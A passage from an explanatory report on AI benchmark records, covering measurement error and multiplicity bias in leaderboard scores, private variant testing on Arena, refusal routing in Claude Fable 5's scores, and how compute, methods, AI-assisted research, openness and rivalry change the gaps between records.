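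Errors of this size can change which model ranks first. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (June 2026) put Gemini 3.5 Flash ahead of Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark for AI agents, by 49.6% ± 3.9 to 45.0% ± 4.1. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.7 points, more than the 4.6-point lead. The 20-point lead in the title is on a different benchmark and is far too large for errors like these to explain.

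### The best score is usually too high

In *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculate how misleading the top score can be. Their simplest example has 1,000 programs guessing the results of 20 coin flips. No program can do better than 50% in the long run, but there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right.

In a more realistic example, 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 3,000 items. The best score will be 91.7% on average. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% would be significantly better by the usual standards, but about nine in ten such advances would score below 91.7% and so look worse than the record.

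Enlarging the test set reduces the bias more than comparing fewer classifiers does. Using 10,000 items instead of 3,000 lowers it from 1.7 points to 1.0, while comparing 100 classifiers instead of 1,000 lowers it only to about 1.4.

Real competitors differ in accuracy and tend to make the same mistakes. Both reduce the bias, because weak systems rarely come first even with luck, and systems that give the same answers get the same score. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the true accuracies between 87.5% and 90% and made the answers moderately correlated, the bias fell to 1.0 points.

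They also applied the method to a Kaggle competition on predicting obesity risk, with 3,498 teams and 13,840 test items. The winner scored 91.16%, but they estimated the best true accuracy at 90.62%. About a third of the teams scored above that estimate. In a competition on diseases of cassava leaves, however, they found that luck probably played no part in the winning score.

Møllersen and Holsbø cite a study that built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-classification benchmarks. Accuracy fell by around 10% on the new sets, but the best methods kept their order. Many records on those benchmarks therefore probably reflected real improvements, even if the scores were inflated.

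### Do the leaders win across the board?

At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined how much support such claims would have on ten public leaderboards that average results over several tasks. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or all 14 where there were fewer, and asked whether the model with the better average passed three tests:

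- **Size.** The average difference between the models must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the difference across tasks.
- **Consistency.** The better model must win on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Stability.** It must keep its lead when someone removes the fifth of the tasks that favour it most.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the better model fails any of these tests. The last column of the table shows how often the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard statistical test, found a significant difference.

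| Leaderboard | Tasks | Fragile pairs | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena regression (tables of data) | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena multiclass | 8 | 59% | 7% |
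| TabArena binary | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM, squared error | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Of all 1,702 pairs, 52% were fragile. Oh compared models on leaderboards and did not check individual papers, so this is not the share of published claims that fail. Most of the pairs also don't involve the leader. The figure for records could well be higher, since fragile pairs on HELM MMLU were most common among the top ten models. The top two models on that leaderboard differed by 0.07 percentage points.

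A fragile lead is also not necessarily due to luck. On HELM MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly and 39% were fragile, so at least 14% were both. In those pairs, the model with the better average probably is better on average, but its advantage is small or concentrated in certain subjects. Conversely, at least 45% of pairs on Open ASR passed all three tests without differing significantly. Open ASR has only eight tasks, so a model can win most of them by luck.

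The stability test is the hardest to pass, and it had the highest failure rate on eight of the ten leaderboards. If the differences across tasks follow a bell curve, a model needs an average difference of about 0.35 standard deviations to pass it, compared with 0.2 for the size test. Oh's results therefore support the claim that "state of the art" often means "best on average, but not across the board" more strongly than the claim that half of all records are noise.

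### Private tests on Arena

A developer can increase its chance of a lucky score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models on Arena in the month before it launched Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. According to Willison, the version of Llama 4 that did well on Arena was not the version Meta released.

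Private testing makes records look easier to set than they are, because 27 trials count as one public attempt. It may also explain some very short leads. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that Google is unlikely to have developed two leading models in a week without testing several versions in parallel. But they had no access to the private ratings, so they couldn't show how much of any lead was due to luck.

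The paper simulates a developer whose variants have an average rating of 1,200, but gives two inconsistent figures for the benefit of testing several of them. In one place, testing ten variants raises the best rating by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the variants' ratings follow a bell curve, the larger gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller one about 27. The estimated benefit therefore depends mostly on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

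In a real experiment, the researchers also submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model to Arena twice, under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That difference is about two standard errors, so the higher-rated version was probably better. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

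Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the ratings of the identical models had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimated that the luckiest of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes and lose that advantage as new votes came in. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high. Either figure exceeds the seven-point lead that put Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026.

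Part of the dispute is about what counts as an unfair advantage. Arena is right that new votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the benefit of choosing the variant that Arena's users like best. Arena considers this benefit legitimate because choosing among variants helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that only some companies knew they could do this. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

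Arena, then called LMArena, published a new policy on 27 May 2025. Under this policy, a score is labelled "provisional" if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and keeps that label until the released model has 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised a public list of retired models and stated that all developers may test several variants. It did not adopt the two main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and to limit each developer to about three variants at a time. Developers can still benefit considerably from luck without exceeding the threshold of ten, since the best of ten identical variants gains about two-thirds as much as the best of 50.

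### A lead that depended on the version

In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160 (reported by ProPakistani). On 16 June, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmarks, listed unrounded scores of 160.87 and 158.90, a lead of almost two points. In Epoch AI's July table, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00.

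Fable 5's score had barely changed between mid-June and July, but GPT-5.5 Pro's had risen by 2.4 points, slightly more than the typical step from one leader to the next. Epoch AI had recently added seven benchmarks to the index, which may explain the change. Claude Opus 4.8 had 158.27 points in July, and a later version of Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.8* lists 160. Fable 5 later regained first place by a point.

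The gaps depend heavily on which version of the scores is used. On the later scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days, then Fable 5 led for 85. On the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for all 132 days until Fable 5.1 came out, if no other model overtook it. That would be the longest lead since GPT-4's.

The July margin of 0.29 points is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The confidence intervals were 158.43 to 170.30 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.16 to 169.22 for Fable 5. But overlapping intervals are a poor test of which model is better, because much of the error is probably common to all the top models. A mistake in the estimated difficulty of a hard benchmark would shift their scores in the same direction. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval also overlaps that of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier and scored almost eight points less.

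The width of the intervals also changes between versions. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 points both in July and in Epoch AI's separate table of record-setting models, but its interval was 8.6 points wide in July and 3.2 in the other table.

### Which model gave the answers?

Some of Fable 5's benchmark answers came from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters that screen prompts on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flags a prompt, Fable 5 either refuses it or passes it to Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers, and their choices made a large difference to the scores on some tests.

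Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused on Humanity's Last Exam. If Opus 4.8 answered those questions about as well as it did the rest of the exam, it contributed around four points to Fable 5's record score of 53%. Fable 5 alone would then have scored about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8's 46%.

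Science tests were more sensitive to how refusals were scored. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores both with the substitute's answers and with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the substitute's answers, ranking 2nd, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. On the overall Vals Index, the difference was only 0.22 points. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, the substitute's answers mainly affected four benchmarks.

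On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and the combined system passed 22.0% of all tasks. GPT-5.5 scored about 24% on both sets. ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests because Anthropic insisted on keeping users' prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted to protect its private questions.

These scores measure different systems, so more questions or repeated runs would not resolve the differences between them. The combined score is closer to what a user with the substitute enabled would get, while the score on unflagged tasks is a better measure of Fable 5 itself. The ECI draws on Epoch AI's own tests, developers' reports and outside leaderboards, so a single estimate could include results that treat refusals differently.

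### How large should an improvement be to count?

A leaderboard can exclude lucky records by requiring a statistically significant improvement. Møllersen and Holsbø describe one, designed by Blum and Hardt in 2015, that shows a new score only if it is significantly better than the previous submission. It is meant to stop competitors from adjusting their systems to random changes in the score.

In the example of ten equal systems, a new record would have to beat the old one by about 2.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. This requirement would cut the expected number of false records after the first from 1.9 to about 0.14.

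The threshold would also exclude many real improvements. Suppose a new system is truly two points better than the record holder and both scores have a standard error of one point. The new system has a 92% chance of scoring higher, but only a 29% chance of winning by the required 2.8 points. It would have to be four points better to have an 80% chance of doing so. If the record holder is the top scorer among ten equally good systems, its score is probably inflated by luck, and a system two points better has only about a 2% chance of clearing the threshold. Retesting the record holder on new questions would remove that disadvantage.

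The ECI's July scores show how strongly a threshold affects real gaps. This table covers the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro:

| Minimum improvement (points) | New leaders | Average gap (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6 | 43 |
| 1 | 5 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 65 |
| 3 | 3 | 86 |
| 4 | 2 | 130 |

Small improvements still count eventually, because the record to beat stays the same until a model exceeds it by the required minimum. With a three-point minimum, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex don't set records, but their gains help explain why GPT-5.4 Pro does a month later. But the delay can be long. With a four-point minimum, GPT-5 would have remained the official leader until 11 December 2025, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.4 points higher in November.

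A more accurate test allows a lower threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at scores near 90%, an evaluator needs about 3,500 questions if the two systems' errors are independent, or about 2,300 if their answers are as strongly correlated as those of the image classifiers that Møllersen and Holsbø used to set their simulations.

Instead of using a fixed threshold, evaluators can also publish the probability that the new model is better. Epoch AI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Each lead change could then count as that fraction of a record, so a near tie would add about half a record.

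## Which research inputs bring the next record sooner?

More computing power, new training methods, more researchers and help from AI can all bring the next record sooner. The evidence is strongest for computing power and training methods, but nobody has measured precisely how much any of the four shortens the gaps.

A research input can shorten the gaps between records by speeding up progress or by letting companies release the same progress in smaller steps. For example, a company that doubles its computing power can train one larger model, which should score higher, or two models of the old size, which mainly adds a release. Comparing the average improvement per record and the yearly gain in the best score before and after the input changes shows how much each contributed to the shorter gaps.

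### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. For this analysis, it extended the index back to December 2021, which gave 149 models, and kept the 17 that had raised the best score. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. A break on 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors.

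The size and date of the change are both uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in 90% of the samples on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. That share probably overstates the evidence for a break, because trying thousands of dates makes it easier to find one by luck. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth acceleration, which might fit the data equally well.

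The 17 scores show how the gaps changed. GPT-4 Turbo came out on 9 April 2024, a day after the estimated break, so it makes a convenient dividing line:

| Period | Gaps | Average gap (days) | Average step (points) | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 6 | 142 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | 10 | 59 | 2.7 | 16.6 |

Progress became about 1.7 times as fast, and the average step shrank by almost a third. If steps had stayed at 3.9 points, the average gap would have fallen to 85 days instead of 59. Faster progress therefore shortened the gap more than smaller steps did.

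The early average depends mostly on GPT-4's lead of about a year and, on these scores, a similar lead by GPT-3.5 before it. GPT-3.5's lead is doubtful because, as Epoch AI notes, scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch AI notes that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers.

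METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates another measure of progress, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models on the index, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of the break and 24 days after the end of its 90% interval. The October break in time horizons fits that release date better.

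Epoch AI's method may have put the break too early. Its two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump like the 10 points that o1-mini and o1 together added to the best score between September and December 2024. To pass close to those scores, the second line has to start rising steeply before September.

As a rough check, the best score rose by 12.7 points a year from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, about 1.5 times the old slope. The near-doubling therefore seems to combine a one-off jump, which brings some records forward, with a smaller lasting acceleration, which can shorten every later gap.

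Non-reasoning models were also improving quickly. On Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by four points in May 2024, before any reasoning model came out. In October 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a non-reasoning model, had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. Both comparisons have wide margins of error, but they suggest that reasoning was not the only cause of improvement.

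Comparing companies gives better evidence than comparing dates. OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year in the 17 months from GPT-4 to August 2024, then by about 17 points a year in the next 16 months. Anthropic's rose by 11.6 points a year between July 2023 and October 2024, then by 14.5 points a year over the following 13 months. OpenAI, which released reasoning models first, therefore sped up much more. Two companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as a larger increase in computing power at OpenAI.

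### More computing power or better methods?

If new methods matter, later models should beat earlier ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on thousands of open-weight models. They used an S-shaped curve to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of computing power. Then they checked whether a curve fitted to one group of models still held for models released in the following months.

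| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Later models better at equal computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Little change |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little change |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Little change |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little change |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Somewhat |
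| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Yes |

On the first four benchmarks, the share of later models that scored above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. A developer that wanted a higher score usually needed more computing power. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of computing power kept rising, so better methods could set records without a larger training run.

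This affects the gaps between records because a large training run takes months, whereas a developer can apply a new method to a model it has already trained. Mathematics records could therefore be broken several times between large runs. Records on knowledge tests should depend more on when the next large model is ready.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models of equal size. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro does not contradict the table, because a newer model of the same size may have trained on far more text, which takes more computing power.

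Computing power was a useful but limited guide to the scores models could attain. Including it reduced the average prediction loss on later models by about a fifth, compared with assuming the same attainable score for every model. The researchers counted only the computing power used to pre-train each base model. If a developer later does a lot of reinforcement learning, any improvement therefore looks like the result of a better method, even though it also took more computing power. The tests over time used open-weight models, so they are only indirect evidence of what sets records for closed ones.

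### How much do researchers add?

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared the contributions of computing power and researchers across the whole field. They combined 8,858 benchmark histories from Papers with Code into a daily index, much as a stock index combines share prices. The index rises on days with new records:

daily growth = weighted average improvement × (histories with a new record / histories added in the past year)

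Each improvement is measured relative to the previous record and weighted by the benchmark's number of results. Suppose two records are broken on the same day, one by 2% on a benchmark with 30 results and the other by 5% on a benchmark with 10. The weighted average is 2.75%. If the archive gained 400 histories in the past year, the index grows by 2.75% × 2/400, or about 0.014%.

The index can't show how long records last, because twice as many records of half the size would produce the same growth. The index also depends on how researchers report their results. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% improvement, but the same change reported as accuracy, from 98% to 99%, counts as about 1%. When researchers add fewer new benchmarks, the same records make the index grow faster.

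Douglas and Verstyuk relate this index, along with counts of papers and patents, to two inputs:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *Y* is output, *A* is productivity, *K* is the stock of computing power in the United States, and *L* is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working there. According to the equation, doubling computing power raises output by 15%, and doubling the number of these workers raises it by 74%.

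If computing power doubles every two years, its contribution to output doubles every ten. The numbers of papers and patents also doubled every ten years over the long run, but the benchmark index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the index grew faster because AI's share of all computing power grew. They cite research showing that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, its contribution alone would double every 2.5 years, matching the index.

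Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 exponent from the share of value added that American research and development firms spent on pay in 2017. This share equals the effect of extra researchers only under standard economic assumptions, including competitive markets. They fitted only the average level of *A* to the benchmark index, so the exponents are not measured effects on records.

With that one adjustment, the equation explained 73% of the variation in 14 yearly values of the index. This is weak evidence of cause, because almost any two series that grow steadily will be strongly correlated. The calendar year would also account for most of the growth in records. Records may also drive the inputs, since new records attract money and researchers. A better test would be whether unusually fast growth in an input comes before unusually fast growth in the index. Fourteen yearly values are too few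 for that, and Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that their sample is small.

Even if the equation is right, a one-time increase in the number of researchers would shorten the gaps between records only for a while, as in Kortum's model of patents. Output would rise to a new level, then grow at its old rate.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Since late 2025, Anthropic's models seem to have been improving about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which reflects well-specified tasks, progress was 1.9 times as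 fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, without AI's help, Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

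Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A single model may account for part of the acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of models than Anthropic's earlier ones, scored far above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress could slow again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.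 In that case, only the faster rate would continue to shorten the gaps between records.

Another possibility is that Anthropic benefited late from the methods that helped OpenAI in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to coding agents, which were much weaker then. But Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if what Anthropic adopted late was reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

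If the whole industry progressed 1.4 times as fast in steps of the same size, the average lead on the ECI would fall from 49 days to 35. That has not happened so far. The four leads between the releases of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November averaged 50 days. The best public score rose by roughly 9 points in those 200 days, or 16 points a year, the same rate as before. This is a rough estimate because it combines rounded scores from different versions of the index. Progress may also have been faster among unreleased models.

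A company can also release more than one model from the same pre-training run. On METR's graph, dprkay identified pairs of models that appear to be earlier and later versions from the same run. The two models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, slightly less than the average step between leaders. A company that released both could set two records instead of one without improving any faster.

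### How much research can agents do?

OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents can do than about how much they speed up progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) presented data on how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

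How much sooner the next model arrives depends not only on these success rates but also on how much of the work consists of such tasks and whether other work has to wait for them. If agents check a training run perfectly but the run still takes two months, the model may arrive no sooner.

Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument about code. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it eight times as fast, while the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the speed.

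OpenAI's figures are consistent with such bottlenecks. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the November charts as showing that agent use rose by about 900% from July while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 considers this evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, assuming the two companies use AI in similar ways. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress if agents help researchers choose better ones.

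In September 2026, OpenAI warned in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, that overall progress would probably not keep up with the report's measures of activity. Experiments per active researcher had reached a high in August, but The Rundown AI notes that available computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how much agents can help with research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are often less clearly specified than benchmark tasks, so agents could keep setting records while speeding up the development of the next model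 much less than one would expect from their scores.

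## How do rivalry, openness and release decisions change the gaps?

Records fall more often when competitors can copy the best solution, and when several competitors are almost equally good. Companies can also change the date of a record by choosing when to release a finished model. A short delay at one company usually has little effect on the average gap, because a rival may set the next record instead.

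### When contests hid the solutions

The best causal evidence on openness comes from 19 programming contests on very hard computing problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the leading solutions throughout. Later contests hid all solutions for the first two days and then disclosed them.

Yin and Wang used this change to compare the hidden phase of the later contests with the same stretch of the fully open ones, and to compare the hidden and open phases within each later contest. In both comparisons, records accumulated faster when contests were open. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same interval, so the average gap between records was less than half as long.

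This fits their model of radical and incremental attempts. Every participant can refine the best program if it is visible, but otherwise most have to refine a worse program or find a better one from scratch.

Neither comparison was a randomised experiment. The open contests came earlier than the hybrid ones, so they had different problems and participants. Comparing phases within a contest avoids that difficulty, but the open phase always came second. Records normally get harder to break as a contest goes on, which would make openness look less useful than it is. On the other hand, participants may have developed good ideas privately during the first two days, and combining them after disclosure could produce a burst of record-breaking that would not have lasted.

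The two comparisons have different weaknesses but show an effect in the same direction, so openness probably did speed up the records. The figure of 2.3 is less certain because it comes from only 19 contests, and the main text gives no margin of error. It also reflects the number of records and not their size. If participants copied the leader and made tiny changes, the number of records could more than double without the best program improving any faster.

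### Does holding the record help?

In contests where solutions stay hidden, only the record holder can refine the best one. Yin and Wang tested whether this matters in data science competitions by comparing the current record holder's attempts with everyone else's. The record holder's chance of setting a new record stayed nearly constant as attempts accumulated, while other participants' chance fell roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts so far.

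The model predicts that the chance for record holders declines slowly, in proportion to 1/ln *n*, where *n* is the attempt number. It falls by half between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, whereas a chance proportional to 1/*n* would fall by 99%.

A record holder with a large advantage per attempt can still lose the lead, because everyone else together makes far more attempts. If the chance that an attempt sets a record after 1,000 attempts were exactly 1/ln *n* for the record holder and 1/*n* for anyone else, those chances would be 14% and 0.1%. The record holder would then need to make about one in 145 of all attempts to have an even chance of setting the next record.

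Skill probably explains part of the advantage. The best competitors are the most likely both to hold the record and to break it, even if seeing the best solution doesn't help them.

Yin and Wang suggest that the same advantage may apply to AI companies that keep their best models closed. The leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offer little support for this. Between Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the leading model changed 20 times, and in ten cases the new leader came from the same company as the old one. But OpenAI made 14 of the 21 leaders, so about ten of the changes would have been within one company even if the same models had come out in random order.

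OpenAI also set records at least as often when it was behind. In the 729 days when it led, it improved on its own leading model nine times, or once every 81 days. In the roughly 250 days when a rival led, it retook the lead five times, or about once every 50 days. With so few records, a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Still, if holding the record were a major advantage, OpenAI should have set records more often while it was ahead.

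One reason may be that, unlike an ordinary contestant, an AI company that has lost the lead still has a model that is nearly as good and can keep refining it. It can also use the rival's product and see its scores, even though the rival keeps the parameters and training methods secret.

### An open contest with a public log

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. A run ends when the model's prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to a target level. Every record comes with its code, so the next contestant can start from it.

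The contest's log, published by Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) as *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives dates and contributors for the first 41 records:

| Period | New records | Best time at the end (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June to 3 October 2024 | 0 | 31.4 |
| 4 October 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 19 | 2.93 |
| 27 January to 23 May 2025 | 0 | 2.93 |
| 24 May to 2 September 2025 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 3 September to 4 October 2025 | 12 | 2.36 |

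The median gap was four days and the mean was 13. Two gaps of about four months each took up nearly half of the 514 days, so openness evidently does not prevent long waits. The calendar gaps are clearly bursty, scoring 0.44 on the burstiness measure that gave −0.42 for recent ECI leads.

The contest's rules affect these figures. A stricter timing method, introduced in February 2025, and a software update raised the January record from 2.93 to 3.01 minutes, so the next record, at 2.99 minutes, was slower than the original time. Records 22 to 25 probably narrowly missed the target error. Jordan and colleagues let them stand because the likely cause was a change Jordan had made to the shared code. Without those four records, the gap that began in January would have lasted 168 days instead of 118.

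Openness helped people take over from one another. From record 11 onwards, 23 of the 31 new records came from people who were not credited on the record they beat. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how a newcomer who had studied language models for six months in their free time contributed most of the improvements behind the burst in 2025. In a closed contest, that person would first have had to rediscover a year of other people's work.

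METR (2026) extends the history to March 2026, with 77 records by 36 contributors and a 31-fold gain in speed. Relatively simple ideas accounted for about 21-fold of that gain. One contestant cut the time 30% by switching to a newly released software library. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing techniques from elsewhere, so the burst of records in late 2024 came partly from catching up with published research.

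The list of records also leaves out many failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a student team that tried about two dozen changes to the current record, most of which made it worse. The one that worked took about 15 lines of code and cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. The team found that replacing an existing part rarely helped, because others had tuned it for months, whereas an added part only had to be better than nothing.

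AI agents also depend on shared records. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on the speedrun and found that they could tune settings and combine methods well but needed new human records to keep improving.

The speedrun has no closed version for comparison, so we can't tell how much openness shortened the gaps. It is also far cheaper to enter than the race between leading AI companies. Yin and Wang's argument implies that open models should improve faster through shared refinements, yet every ECI leader since GPT-4 has been closed. This suggests that other advantages, such as computing power, have mattered more, but it doesn't refute the argument, which compares open and closed systems that are otherwise alike.

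### How many rivals are close enough to matter?

If several companies are equally advanced and improve steadily, each new model beats everything released before it. The average lead is then the time between one company's releases divided by the number of companies. Dave and colleagues found that a company takes 3.47 months on average to beat its own best ECI score, or about 106 days:

| Equally advanced companies | Average lead (days) |
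|---|---|
| 1 | 106 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 4 | 26 |

The actual average since early 2024 is 49 days, about what two equal companies would produce. This comparison is crude because the 106 days is an average over eight developers, some of which have never led. It also shows that rivalry can shorten leads without speeding up progress, since two companies on the same trend divide it into smaller steps.

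Companies that are further behind add few records. Suppose two equal companies take turns setting a record every 53 days, and a third is six weeks behind them. A new model from the third company takes the lead only if neither of the others has released one in the previous six weeks, which is true about a fifth of the time. A company two months behind would never lead, however often it released models.

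The 2026 AI Index reported four companies within 25 points of one another on Arena. At a 25-point difference, users would prefer the higher-rated model in about 54 of every 100 votes. By the table above, four equal companies would produce leads of less than four weeks, about half the length of those on the ECI. However, similar Arena ratings do not show that the companies are equal on the tests behind the ECI, or that they release their best models equally often.

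GPT-4 led for a year before Anthropic, and later Google, began to take the lead. Leads have been shorter since then, probably partly because there are more rivals, but progress also sped up at about the same time, and one index isn't enough to separate the two causes.

### When a model exists and when it comes out

A company can finish a model weeks or months before releasing it. Like delays in evaluation, delays in release change the gaps only if they differ between models. If every company holds its models for two months, all the records arrive two months late and the gaps stay the same. A delay can also keep a model from setting a record if a rival releases a better model first.

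A model made available in stages has several possible dates. A company may use it internally, then offer it to selected customers, and later release a version with more safeguards to everyone. Claude Fable 5, for example, was the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A history that includes restricted models may therefore list different records from one limited to public models.

A released model can also become unavailable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. If Fable 5 was one of them, customers could use it on only about 65 of the 85 days it led.

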